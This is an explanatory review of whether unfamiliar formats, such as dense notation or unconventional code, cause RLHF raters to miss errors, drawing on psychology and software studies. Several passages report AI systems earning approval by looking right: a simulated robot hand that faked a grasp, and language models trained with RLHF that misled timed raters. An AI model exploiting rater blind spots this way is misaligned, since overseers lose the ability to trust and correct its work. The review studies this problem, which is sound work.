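# Unfamiliar output formats and the errors human raters miss

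## How raters shape models, and what counts as an unfamiliar format

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces answers, people called raters judge them, and training makes the kinds of answer they judged well more common. Raters often work under time pressure, and when they approve a wrong answer, training rewards the mistake.

Raters may miss some errors because an answer uses a layout, notation or phrasing they are not used to checking. Whether unfamiliar formats cause raters to miss more errors is a separate question from whether training could unintentionally push models towards those formats. The evidence on these questions comes from psychology, software engineering, mathematics and machine learning.

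### The training loop

RLHF took its present shape in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but tedious to specify in code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short clips and picks the one closer to a backflip, software works out a scoring rule that best explains the picks, and the robot trains to score well on that rule. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 picks, which took one person less than an hour.

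With language models, answers take the place of clips:

1. Developers take a prompt and sample two or more answers to it from the model.
2. A rater reads the answers and picks the better one, or marks a single answer as right or wrong.
3. Developers train a reward model, usually itself a language model, to predict the raters' judgements. It gives every answer a single number.
4. The language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

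The third step usually rests on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices. It uses only those choices, so a rater who picked A because it was correct looks the same in the data as one who picked it because it had tidy headings and time was running out.

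RLHF is now one part of "post-training", according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. AI models also supply many of the judgements that once came from people. Still, according to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The errors that raters miss presumably matter most in answers that no program can check.

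### Correct, approved and rewarded

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. R* is what developers actually want, such as a program being correct. Determining it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. R^human is the verdict of an individual rater with limited time. R^train is the number used in training, normally the reward model's score.

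This process can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model can fail to match the raters. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare words because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly. Anyone who looks at that output can see that it is bad. Second, the raters themselves can be wrong, and then a reward model that matches them perfectly will reproduce their error. More data of the same kind will not help. If unfamiliar formats do damage, they do it through rater error, which is the gap between R* and R^human.

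The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Either rate alone can mislead about how accurate a rater is. A rater who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. If an unfamiliar notation makes a rater suspicious of every answer, the false positive rate drops even though the rater is no better at finding errors.

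When time is short, approval becomes a less reliable sign of correctness, because a rater who cannot check everything has to go by something else. Wen and colleagues point to earlier findings that people under load overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Pay can make this worse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that employers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners.

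*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and a partner organisation, TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. Of these, 69% had to meet an estimated average time per task, and more than half of that group thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One former rater described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Only 13% said they never got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, and the sample includes content moderators and people who rate search results, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

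Google had encouraged its raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. Under a rule like that, an error in a part the rater cannot follow may not affect the rating.

Time pressure only partly explains why raters miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

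### The robot hand

The 2017 project also produced an early case of raters approving failed attempts at a task. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp even though the hand held nothing, and raters approved. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

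The fix made it easier for a person to tell from the picture whether the hand was holding anything, while the task and the robot stayed the same.

Casper and colleagues classify the robot hand case as partial observability, because a flat image of a three-dimensional scene leaves out information that the rater needs. They add that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing information. This can happen with a written answer, where every word is on the screen but the rater may not read every line.

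### What format covers

Format is everything about an answer that can change while its claims stay the same. This is wider than everyday usage, and wider than Lambert's, in which format means how an answer is structured, with its lists and line breaks. It takes in at least the following:

- Structure. A comparison of two phone contracts can go contract by contract or feature by feature.
- Notation. The sum (3 + 4) × 2 can also take the form × + 3 4 2, with each operator in front of the things it applies to.
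- Framing. Of 100 patients, 90 survived, or 10 died.

The two versions in each pair state the same facts, but one takes the reader more work to find them. A reader who wants to know which contract has the lower monthly fee looks in one place in the feature-by-feature version and in two places in the other. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) argues that when a text and a diagram carry the same information, the diagram typically displays things that the text leaves implicit and its reader has to compute, "sometimes at great cost".

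An unfamiliar format is one that a given rater has rarely had to check, so whether a format is unfamiliar depends on the rater. Notation that puts operators in front is routine for Lisp programmers but puzzling to most other people. The same wrong answer can therefore have a high false positive rate with one group of raters and a low one with another.

The word "check" also matters, because someone can have read hundreds of tables without ever looking for a wrong cell in one. An unfamiliar format can still be a good one. Prefix notation, for example, puts operators before their operands and so needs no brackets, which is an advantage to people who know it.

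### One wrong answer in two formats

A car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then 60 km back at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, because it covers 120 km in three hours. The tempting answer is 45 km/h. *Average speed and percentage* (Bourne, 2009) poses a puzzle with the same two speeds and remarks that this kind always catches students out.

Here is the wrong answer in plain steps:

1. To get the average speed, multiply each speed by the share of driving time spent at it, and add the results.
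2. The car spends half of its driving time at each speed.
3. Half of 30 plus half of 60 is 45, so the average speed is 45 km/h.

And here it is as one formula, where tᵢ is the time at speed vᵢ and T is the total time:

v̄ = Σ (tᵢ/T) vᵢ = ½ · 30 + ½ · 60 = 45 km/h

Both versions contain the same claims and the same mistake. In the plain version, the mistake is in step 2, in a sentence about a car, and a reader who pictures the trip can object to it. The way out takes two hours and the way back takes one, so the car spends two thirds of the time at 30 and one third at 60. Its average speed is therefore ⅔ · 30 + ⅓ · 60 = 40.

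The error in the formula is in the two ½s. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal it, because 15 plus 30 is 45. To catch the error, the reader has to work out that tᵢ/T means a share of time, notice that ½ is therefore a claim about this particular trip, and then calculate the hours. This is the same check as before, except that the reader must first decode the formula.

The reverse would be true for some readers. A person who works with weighted averages every day may check the weights first and see the problem at once, while a hurried reader of the plain version may accept step 2 without checking it. Plain wording doesn't guarantee that readers will catch the error. *Introducing the Harmonic Mean Solving a Tourist's Problem*, a classroom exercise on the same kind of question, anticipates that some students will take the ordinary average of the speeds.

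A third version could list the driving times, two hours and one hour, which would make the error stand out even more. But that version would add two claims, so it would change the content as well as the format. When both change, we can't attribute a difference in how many errors raters catch to the format alone.

### Looking right and being costly to check

An unfamiliar format could make a rater miss an error in two ways. The answer may look better than it is. A line of compact algebra can look like an expert's work, so the rater may trust it before checking it. Or the answer may take more time to check than the rater has. A rater with 40 seconds left may know that a formula needs decoding but be unable to finish.

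The routes need different remedies. More time helps a rater who ran out of it, but does little for one who never felt a need to check. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care, which they class as a tractable problem, from the fact that people can be misled, which they class as a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

When a format takes too much effort to check fully, the kind of error that results depends on what raters do when in doubt. An unfinished check leads to a false positive only if the rater then approves the output. A rater who rejects whatever remains unclear will produce false rejections instead. Instructions can change how raters handle these cases.

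### Detection and selection

Researchers can test whether a format makes errors harder to detect by giving raters the same errors in different formats and counting how many they catch. This doesn't establish whether training selects for such formats, which also depends on what raters prefer and how training uses those preferences. Raters might miss more errors in a dense notation and yet dislike it so much that training eliminates it. They might also favour long answers or particular layouts for reasons unrelated to errors. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases in preference data, and considers them easier to detect and mitigate in training than biases such as a preference for flattery.

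Both effects can occur without anyone intending them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of raters who see only part of what an AI system did. It defines a behaviour's overestimation error as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if there is no excess. Underestimation error is the reverse. If answers are either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject them, the average overestimation error across the wrong answers is the false positive rate.

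When the system that looks best to raters is not the one that is truly best, it has a larger gap between apparent and true value than the truly best system does. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the system that looks best must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Less underestimation can be harmless, since it may only mean that good work is easier to see. More overestimation means that raters are fooled more often or more badly.

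The proof by Lang and colleagues assumes that raters lack information. It does not require any intent to fool them, and it does not cover raters who have the full answer but too little time to read it. Evidence for that case has to come from experiments. In one, Wen and colleagues found that timed raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with ordinary RLHF.

If raters accept wrong answers in a dense notation slightly more often than the same wrong answers in plain steps, the reward model learns to score the notation slightly higher, and training makes it more common. The same process makes the notation rarer if raters reject answers they cannot follow.

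## How ease of reading affects judgement

Whether raters approve or reject answers they find hard to follow depends partly on how people react to difficulty in general. Psychologists call the felt ease of taking in information processing fluency, and its opposite disfluency. Many things can change fluency without changing the claims. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

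### Ease as a sign of truth

Familiar material is easier to process than new material, so people who find a statement easy to read tend to think they have come across it before, even if the ease comes only from crisp printing. They then treat familiarity as a sign of truth, because a claim they seem to have heard before is probably one that many others believe. Song and Schwarz (2008) describe this reasoning in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* and cite two experiments consistent with it. In one, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" true when the text colour made them easy to read. In the other, people accepted a rhyming saying ("woes unite foes") more readily than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning.

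Participants in both experiments rated the truth of statements. Few people know Chile well enough to check a statement about its cities, so the participants had to rely mostly on a feeling. By contrast, a rater who misses an error may know enough to catch it but not suspect that anything is wrong.

### Two opposite predictions

If people trust a text more when it is easy to read, they might be suspicious of one that is hard to read. A reader who struggles with a sentence may take the difficulty as a warning and reread it slowly. In that case, an odd format would make raters more careful and the false positive rate would fall.

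Raters have limited attention, so the effort they spend on reading is not available for checking. If reading an unfamiliar format uses up their attention, they would miss more errors. The false positive rate, meaning the share of incorrect outputs they accept, would then rise unless they reject whatever they haven't finished checking.

A lower false positive rate can also come from distrust alone, without better checking. Suppose a rater sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in a familiar format, approves 40 of the wrong ones and rejects 10 of the correct ones. With the same number of answers in an unfamiliar format, the rater approves 30 wrong ones and rejects 20 correct ones. The false positive rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the rater still makes 50 mistakes and has only become more likely to reject answers. An experiment can distinguish distrust from better checking only if it includes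 sound material as well as faulty material.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people usually say "two", although they know that it was Noah who had the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Because people already have the knowledge they need, the question tests whether they detect the error. Warning them that the text may contain distortions does not eliminate the illusion, but replacing Moses with Nixon does. In the explanation that Song and Schwarz consider best supported, readers first make a rough match between the question and what they know, and they inspect the wording closely only if the match fails. Moses passes the rough match because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water.

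Song and Schwarz expected a hard-to-read font to make a question feel less familiar, so that readers would inspect it closely. They gave 32 undergraduates two questions in either black Arial or grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and asked participants to answer "can't say" to those. The first question, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the Moses question. Another 60 undergraduates followed the same procedure with a question about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (the person swallowed was Jonah).

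| Question and answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses: "two" (wrong) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses: "can't say" (right) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Sound question, same people: "Switzerland" (right) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Joshua: "whale" or "fish" (wrong) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua: "can't say" (right) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
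| Sound question, same people: "Switzerland" (right) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

With the hard font, fewer people fell for the trick questions, but fewer also got the sound question right, though that drop was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Averaged over the two questions, the first group of students answered 47% correctly in either font, and the second group answered 43% correctly in the easy font and 45% in the hard one. Song and Schwarz conclude that a hard font makes people less willing to rely on the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. They add that closer attention alone would not explain the result, because it would not make anyone worse at the sound question about Switzerland.

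That looks more like distrust than better checking. It would be a bad trade for a rater who sees mostly correct answers.

The groups were small, each experiment had only one trick question, and later attempts to repeat the result have had conflicting outcomes. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a test with 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. On the Moses question, 69% of those who saw it in a normal font answered "two", compared with 66% of those who saw it in a hard-to-read font, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a student project with 52 people online, found the effect. There, 23 of 25 people answered "two" with the easy-to-read font and 18 of 26 with the hard-to-read font (p = 0.04).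 If one more person in the easy-font group had caught the error, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The warning about ill-formed questions may explain the disagreement. Allen and colleagues kept it, but the people in Boston didn't receive one. Perhaps a hard font helps only readers who already expect mistakes. That would matter here because raters do expect them, but the evidence comes from fewer than 150 people.

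It is also unclear whether people need to slow down to catch this kind of error. On the standard account, people who fall for the illusion don't suspect a mistake, and people who avoid it deliberately correct their first answer. Beucler revised that account after three experiments, reported in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025). If some readers notice the wrong name straight away, a format that slows them down may not help them much.

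### Hard fonts and reasoning problems

The best-known evidence that difficulty sharpens thinking is a 2007 experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

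Forty Princeton students took the test. Those who read it in a normal font solved 1.90 of the three problems on average, and those who read it in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues proposed that students mistook difficulty in reading the problems for difficulty in solving them, and so thought harder. Daniel Kahneman and Malcolm Gladwell retold the result in bestselling books.

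Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, 13 of them their own, for a total of 7,367 people. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer to 0.05 more correct answers with the hard font. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard font.

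They also worked out where the original result probably came from. The hard font's whole advantage came from a problem about machines, with none from the bat and the ball. The problem asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. In the hard font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 in the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group had apparently done unusually badly by chance. If that group had matched the larger sample, the p-value of the original experiment would have been 0.36, far from significant.

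Alter and colleagues later suggested that the font helps only able people, since extra thought is no use to someone who cannot solve the problem anyway. Meyer and colleagues tested this and found no benefit among Yale undergraduates or at any level of performance on an intelligence test. They also found none among the 2,145 people who solved all three problems once they had learned that the tempting answers were wrong. These people had the ability to solve the problems, but the font had not prompted them to use it on the first try.

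The hard-to-read font slowed people down a little, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that measured time, but it didn't make them more accurate. They may have spent the extra time reading the text or thinking about the font.

Meyer and colleagues also note that a hard-to-read font can seem to improve scores when it doesn't help anyone. If people see a questionnaire before they agree to fill it in, the font may drive away the least motivated, which raises the average score of those who remain. The same could happen wherever raters may skip a task, because those who agree to rate a hard-to-read answer could already be more careful than average.

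Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, extended the test to verbal problems that need no arithmetic. Among 310 people, a hard-to-read font made no difference to these either, and people who were good with numbers gained no more from it than others. Their updated meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the mathematical problems gives an effect of g = −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), so even the top of the interval is a trivial benefit.

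A second experiment by Sirota and colleagues, with 311 people, makes the null result more informative because it shows that people had room to improve. Instructing them to pay attention to the verbal problems and reflect on them substantially raised the solution rate.

All of these problems require people to produce an answer, whereas a rater judges an existing one. Syllogisms, which are problems about what follows from two premises, are somewhat closer to checking an argument. In another of the 2007 experiments, 41 students answered 64% of moderately difficult syllogisms correctly in a hard font and 42% in an easy one. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, reran this experiment with 6,935 people. Participants solved an average of 1.03 syllogisms in the hard font and 1.06 in the easy one.

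The original claim still appears in advice about AI. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won’t die*, quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools to help people find and correct errors. Collins traces the advice to the 2007 paper, which had 1,442 citations by November 2025. The two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139.

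### Causal illusions and pseudo-profound statements

Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, looked for the effect in a task that has less to do with calculation. They asked 116 students to imagine being doctors and review the records of 40 patients, half of whom had taken an invented drug. For some students the drug was useless, as 15 of the 20 treated patients recovered and so did 15 of the 20 untreated patients. People usually credit such a drug with some effect because they see so many recoveries. For other students the drug worked, and only 3 of the 20 untreated patients recovered.

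On a scale from 0 to 100, students who read the records in a hard-to-read font rated the useless drug about 12 points lower than those who read them in Arial. The font made no significant difference to ratings of the drug that worked. Students rated the working drug only about 3 points above the useless one in Arial, but about 21 points above it in the hard-to-read font. This looks like better checking, since students became more sceptical only of the useless drug. But they were rating drugs rather than looking for mistakes in a text.

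The finding has not held up well. In *Does perceptual disfluency affect the illusion of causality?*, Dalla Bona and Vicovaro (2024) varied the contrast between text and background with 200 people online and found no effect on the illusion. They then varied the font, as in the original study, with another 100 people and again found no effect. Participants in both experiments found the less legible text harder to read, so the lack of effect can't be explained by a manipulation too weak to notice.

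Hard-to-read fonts seem to have a more consistent effect on how impressed people are. In *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023) showed people grammatical but empty statements from a website that generates them, in either plain Calibri or an ornate script. Another of the four studies used paragraphs from randomly generated essays in a postmodernist style. Overall, people rated the meaningless texts lower when the font was hard to read.

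The score averaged four ratings of how profound, believable, understandable and meaningful each text was. An ornate script could lower the average simply by making the text harder to read, which would reduce its rating for understandability. Lower ratings for nonsense indicate better judgement only if sensible statements in the same font keep their ratings. Because the ratings measure perceived quality, they are as consistent with simple distrust as with closer scrutiny.

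### Odd formats as a warning signal

The font studies give little reason to expect that an odd format will put raters on guard, or that the formats hardest to check will get the most checking. In large samples, on problems with right answers, the effect of a hard-to-read font is close to zero. The positive results come mostly from small samples. In the clearest of them, on the Moses illusion, people who read the hard font were also less accurate on the question that contained no error.

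Even if the effect is real, it may not last long in raters. Song and Schwarz expect it to disappear when people notice what is making the text hard to read, because they then blame the font and not the content. A rater who has seen fifty answers in the same awkward layout will presumably blame the layout.

The same studies also don't support the opposite fear, that hard-to-read text uses up attention and hides errors, because people did no worse on the reasoning problems in a bad font. But they were free to take the few extra seconds the font required, and a rater on a strict time limit may not be.

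Slowing readers down can help them check a text if it also directs their attention, as highlighting does but a hard-to-read font does not. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which people looked for inaccuracies and omissions in AI-generated text. Moderate friction, in the form of two kinds of highlighting, led them to scrutinise the text more carefully without taking much longer.

### Unfamiliar notation is a different kind of difficulty

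A hard-to-read font makes letters harder to recognise, but it does not change what the words mean. Unfamiliar notation can be clearly printed and still leave a reader unsure what it means, as with the ½ in the formula for average speed.

Pale grey italics look like a printing fault, while a line of algebra looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. So even if a hard-to-read font did make readers suspicious, notation could make them more trusting. The null results for fonts therefore don't establish how notation affects their judgement.

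Reading in a foreign language is a closer comparison, since it makes text harder to understand rather than harder to see. In *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (2023), Muda, Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments with 570 proficient bilinguals in total, who were less accurate at telling true headlines from false ones in their foreign language than in their native one. This is some of the more direct evidence that people miss falsehoods in text that is hard to process, although spotting a false headline depends on knowledge of the world as well as careful reading.

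Other work points to no effect. *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* describes two experiments in which university students found fake stories about equally credible in either language. The authors had thought that a foreign language might make readers more analytical and so less credulous. Neither set of experiments supports that idea.

The most direct evidence on notation itself comes from an experiment in Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers there were too much in awe of equations. Eriksson recruited 200 people online who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research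 from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence gave an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", but neither abstract mentioned such effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

The nonsense raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, but the effect varied with the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
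|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The average advantage is also small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points.

Eriksson asked participants to rate quality, not to find mistakes. Some may have noticed that the sentence didn't fit and assumed that it made sense to a specialist. Still, the sentence was a flaw, and a reader who recognised it as one had reason to lower the rating. For a developer who trains on ratings, it makes little difference whether the rater missed the flaw or noticed it and didn't lower the rating.

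The design also doesn't show how much of the effect is due to notation, because the extra sentence added a claim as well as an equation, and no group saw a similar sentence in plain words. Perhaps any mention of a model would have made the research sound more thorough. The experiment apparently has no direct replication, which is a reason for caution after what happened to the font studies.

Eriksson cites a related 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the addition, while neuroscience experts found them no more satisfying, or even less so. Both studies fit the idea that technical material impresses people who can't evaluate it, so an unfamiliar format could do harm that a bad font does not.

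Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself protects people, and those who choose a scientific degree may differ in other ways. Experience of reading research did not protect participants. Those who had read over 100 reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read 10 to 100.

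## How the form of code affects the bugs reviewers find

Two programs can look quite different and still do exactly the same thing, which anyone can confirm by running them. If people misread one version more often than the other, the content can't be the reason. This makes code a cleaner test of the effect of format than Eriksson's abstracts, where the equation came with an extra claim.

The experiments on code measure whether a reader can tell what a program does (comprehension), how long this takes (speed), and whether the reader notices that the program does something it shouldn't (bug detection). A reviewer's job is bug detection, but most of the experiments measure comprehension or speed. The three are related, since a person who misreads a line is unlikely to see what is wrong with it. But a confused reader may reject the program anyway, and a reader who understands every line may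 not notice that one is missing.

### How reviewers check a program

Suppose a model has written a program that averages the numbers a user types in. An experienced reviewer may recognise the pattern. A total and a counter start at zero, a loop adds to them, and a division at the end gives the average. In *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne describes how programmers use such stored patterns, called plans or schemas, to fill in what they haven't read yet. In one experiment, Détienne showed experienced programmers a program one instruction at a time and asked what they expected from the rest. When a variable started at 1, they took it for a counter and expected a later line to add 1 to it.

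A reviewer who doesn't recognise the program can trace it by hand, picking an input, following the instructions in order and tracking every value. Tracing works on any code the reviewer can decode, but it is slow and easy to get wrong. The reviewer can also run the program on a few test inputs and look at the results.

An unusual form mainly makes bugs harder to recognize on sight. It also slows tracing, because each line takes longer to decode. The form doesn't affect test results, but tests reveal only the bugs that the chosen inputs trigger. A rater who can't run the program and has only a few minutes to read it therefore can't rely on quick recognition and may not have time to trace the code.

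Reviewers may also miss bugs when a program closely resembles a familiar pattern. They fill in the rest from memory, much as readers of the Moses question overlook the wrong name.

### Atoms of confusion

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that make people misjudge what a program does. They call these pieces atoms of confusion. According to NYU's *Atoms of Confusion* (2017), the research group's own account, the candidates came from a contest for small programs in the language C that are as hard to read as possible. Here is one of them next to a plain equivalent:

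| Confusing version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| `int V1 = 013;` | `int V1 = 11;` |
| `printf("%d\n", V1);` | `printf("%d\n", V1);` |

Both versions print 11. In C, a whole number that begins with a zero is in base 8, so 013 stands for one eight and three ones. A reader who doesn't know this will probably expect 13.

*Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the first experiment. The experiment tested 19 candidate patterns using 63 pairs of code snippets averaging four lines each. One snippet in each pair contained the pattern, and the other did the same job without it. Each of the 73 participants saw 84 snippets and wrote down what each would print. For 15 of the 19 patterns, participants made significantly more mistakes on the snippets that contained the pattern.

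*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) also reports a second experiment, in which 43 people worked through longer programs. Some programs kept the confusing patterns, and others had plain code in their place. Error rates were significantly higher on the programs that kept the patterns, so the effect isn't limited to four-line puzzles.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* repeated the snippet experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake on the version with the pattern. When they saw both versions, they judged the one with the pattern more confusing or less readable for 10 of the 14. So for at least three patterns, students rated a version worse without making clearly more mistakes on it. Raters' complaints about readability may therefore be an unreliable indicator of where they make mistakes.

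These patterns are also common in professional software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) searched 14 popular open-source projects in C and C++, including the Linux kernel, and found one of the 15 confirmed patterns every 23 lines on average. The patterns correlated strongly with bug fixes, which is some evidence that they lead to real bugs, but the most difficult parts of a program might contain more of both.

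A pattern that turns up every 23 lines is almost certainly familiar to people who work on such projects. Some of these patterns may be hard to read regardless of the reader's experience. The experiments show that form affects comprehension even when behaviour stays the same, but they don't show whether the cause is unfamiliarity or inherent difficulty.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Counts of right and wrong outputs don't show what people were thinking, so in the 2020 follow-up Gopstein and colleagues asked 14 programmers to talk while they worked through eight snippets each. Five were students and nine were professionals, including five who wrote a popular C++ library. Of their 112 answers, 17 were wrong, all on the confusing versions, and four of the students gave 14 of the wrong answers.

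The researchers attributed nine of the 17 errors at least partly to unfamiliarity, meaning that the person seemed never to have seen the construct before. All nine came from students. One student saw the number 013 and wondered whether the leading zero might be an error. He then reasoned that ignoring the zero would make sense for reading fixed-width numbers from data files, and answered 13. He had to give an answer, whereas a rater could look up the notation or reject the program. But a rater in a hurry might also explain away something odd by inventing a sensible purpose for it.

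Another student knew that some languages mark base 8 with a leading zero but guessed that C did not. After the researcher corrected him, he still got 9 instead of 11. Knowing what a notation means is not quite enough if the reader has no practice using it.

In seven of the 17 errors, the cause was partly or entirely something other than the confusing pattern. One snippet was supposed to test whether people know the order in which C applies "and" and "or", but the two students who got it wrong did so for other reasons. One didn't know that C treats the number 2 as true, and the other thought that a condition had to contain a variable.

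One of the library authors got the same snippet right despite having the order of operations wrong. He believed that "and" and "or" rank equally and apply from left to right, but in C "and" goes first, as multiplication goes before addition. The snippet's condition, "0 and 1 or 2", comes out the same either way. With "2 or 1 and 0", his method would probably have given the wrong result, just as working from left to right through 2 + 1 × 0 gives 0 instead of 2.

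Gopstein and colleagues list six cases in which someone got part of a snippet right for the wrong reason, and three of these ended in a correct final answer. They conclude that experiments counting correct outputs may underestimate how much people misunderstand. A rater who approves a correct program may likewise have misread it, and the same misreading could lead them to approve a wrong program that differs by one small change. To measure how well raters catch bugs, developers have to give them programs that contain bugs.

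### What experts lose when code breaks convention

The most direct tests of unfamiliarity date from the early 1980s, when a group at Yale wrote pairs of programs. One program in each pair followed the habits of most programmers, and the other worked but broke them. *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, by Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, used a program that averages numbers until the user types 99999.

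The conventional version checks each number and leaves out the stop signal, 99999. The unconventional version adds the 99999 to the total but compensates by starting the total at −99999. Its counter has to start at −1 because it counts the stop signal too. If a user types 10, 20 and 99999, the total ends at 30 and the counter at 2, which gives the correct average of 15. If the counter started at 0, the program would divide by 3 and give 10.

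The researchers removed the line that sets the counter and asked programmers to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. With the conventional version, 37 of 47 people (79%) got it right, compared with 3 of 44 (7%) with the unconventional one. The unconventional version was shorter and had less nesting, so it should have been easier by standard measures of complexity.

People who completed the conventional program correctly took 2.26 minutes on average. The three who got the unconventional one right took nearly four minutes, but the 41 who got it wrong took only 2.42. Most people apparently didn't notice that the unconventional program needed extra care, or at least didn't spend much more time on it. This fits the font studies, in which an odd appearance did little to make people think harder.

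These "advanced" programmers had completed at least two semesters of programming, so they were not very experienced. They also had to fill in a missing line rather than judge an existing one. Still, a reviewer who would have written a zero there would probably have accepted a zero in someone else's code.

Soloway and Ehrlich published a larger set of experiments in 1984. Participants filled in missing lines in programs, some of which broke conventions such as giving a variable a name that reflects its function and leaving out code that will never be used. The participants included 94 novices, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry, according to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015). Davies (1992) reports in *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming* that experts filled in 61% of the missing lines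 correctly and novices 48%, but that the experts did no better than the novices on the unconventional programs.

If those programs had simply been harder, both groups' scores should have fallen by a similar amount. The experts' scores fell further, which suggests they were relying on expectations that the novices didn't have yet. The experts' mistakes also suggest this, since Détienne notes that they tended to complete the unconventional programs with the line that would have been right in a conventional one.

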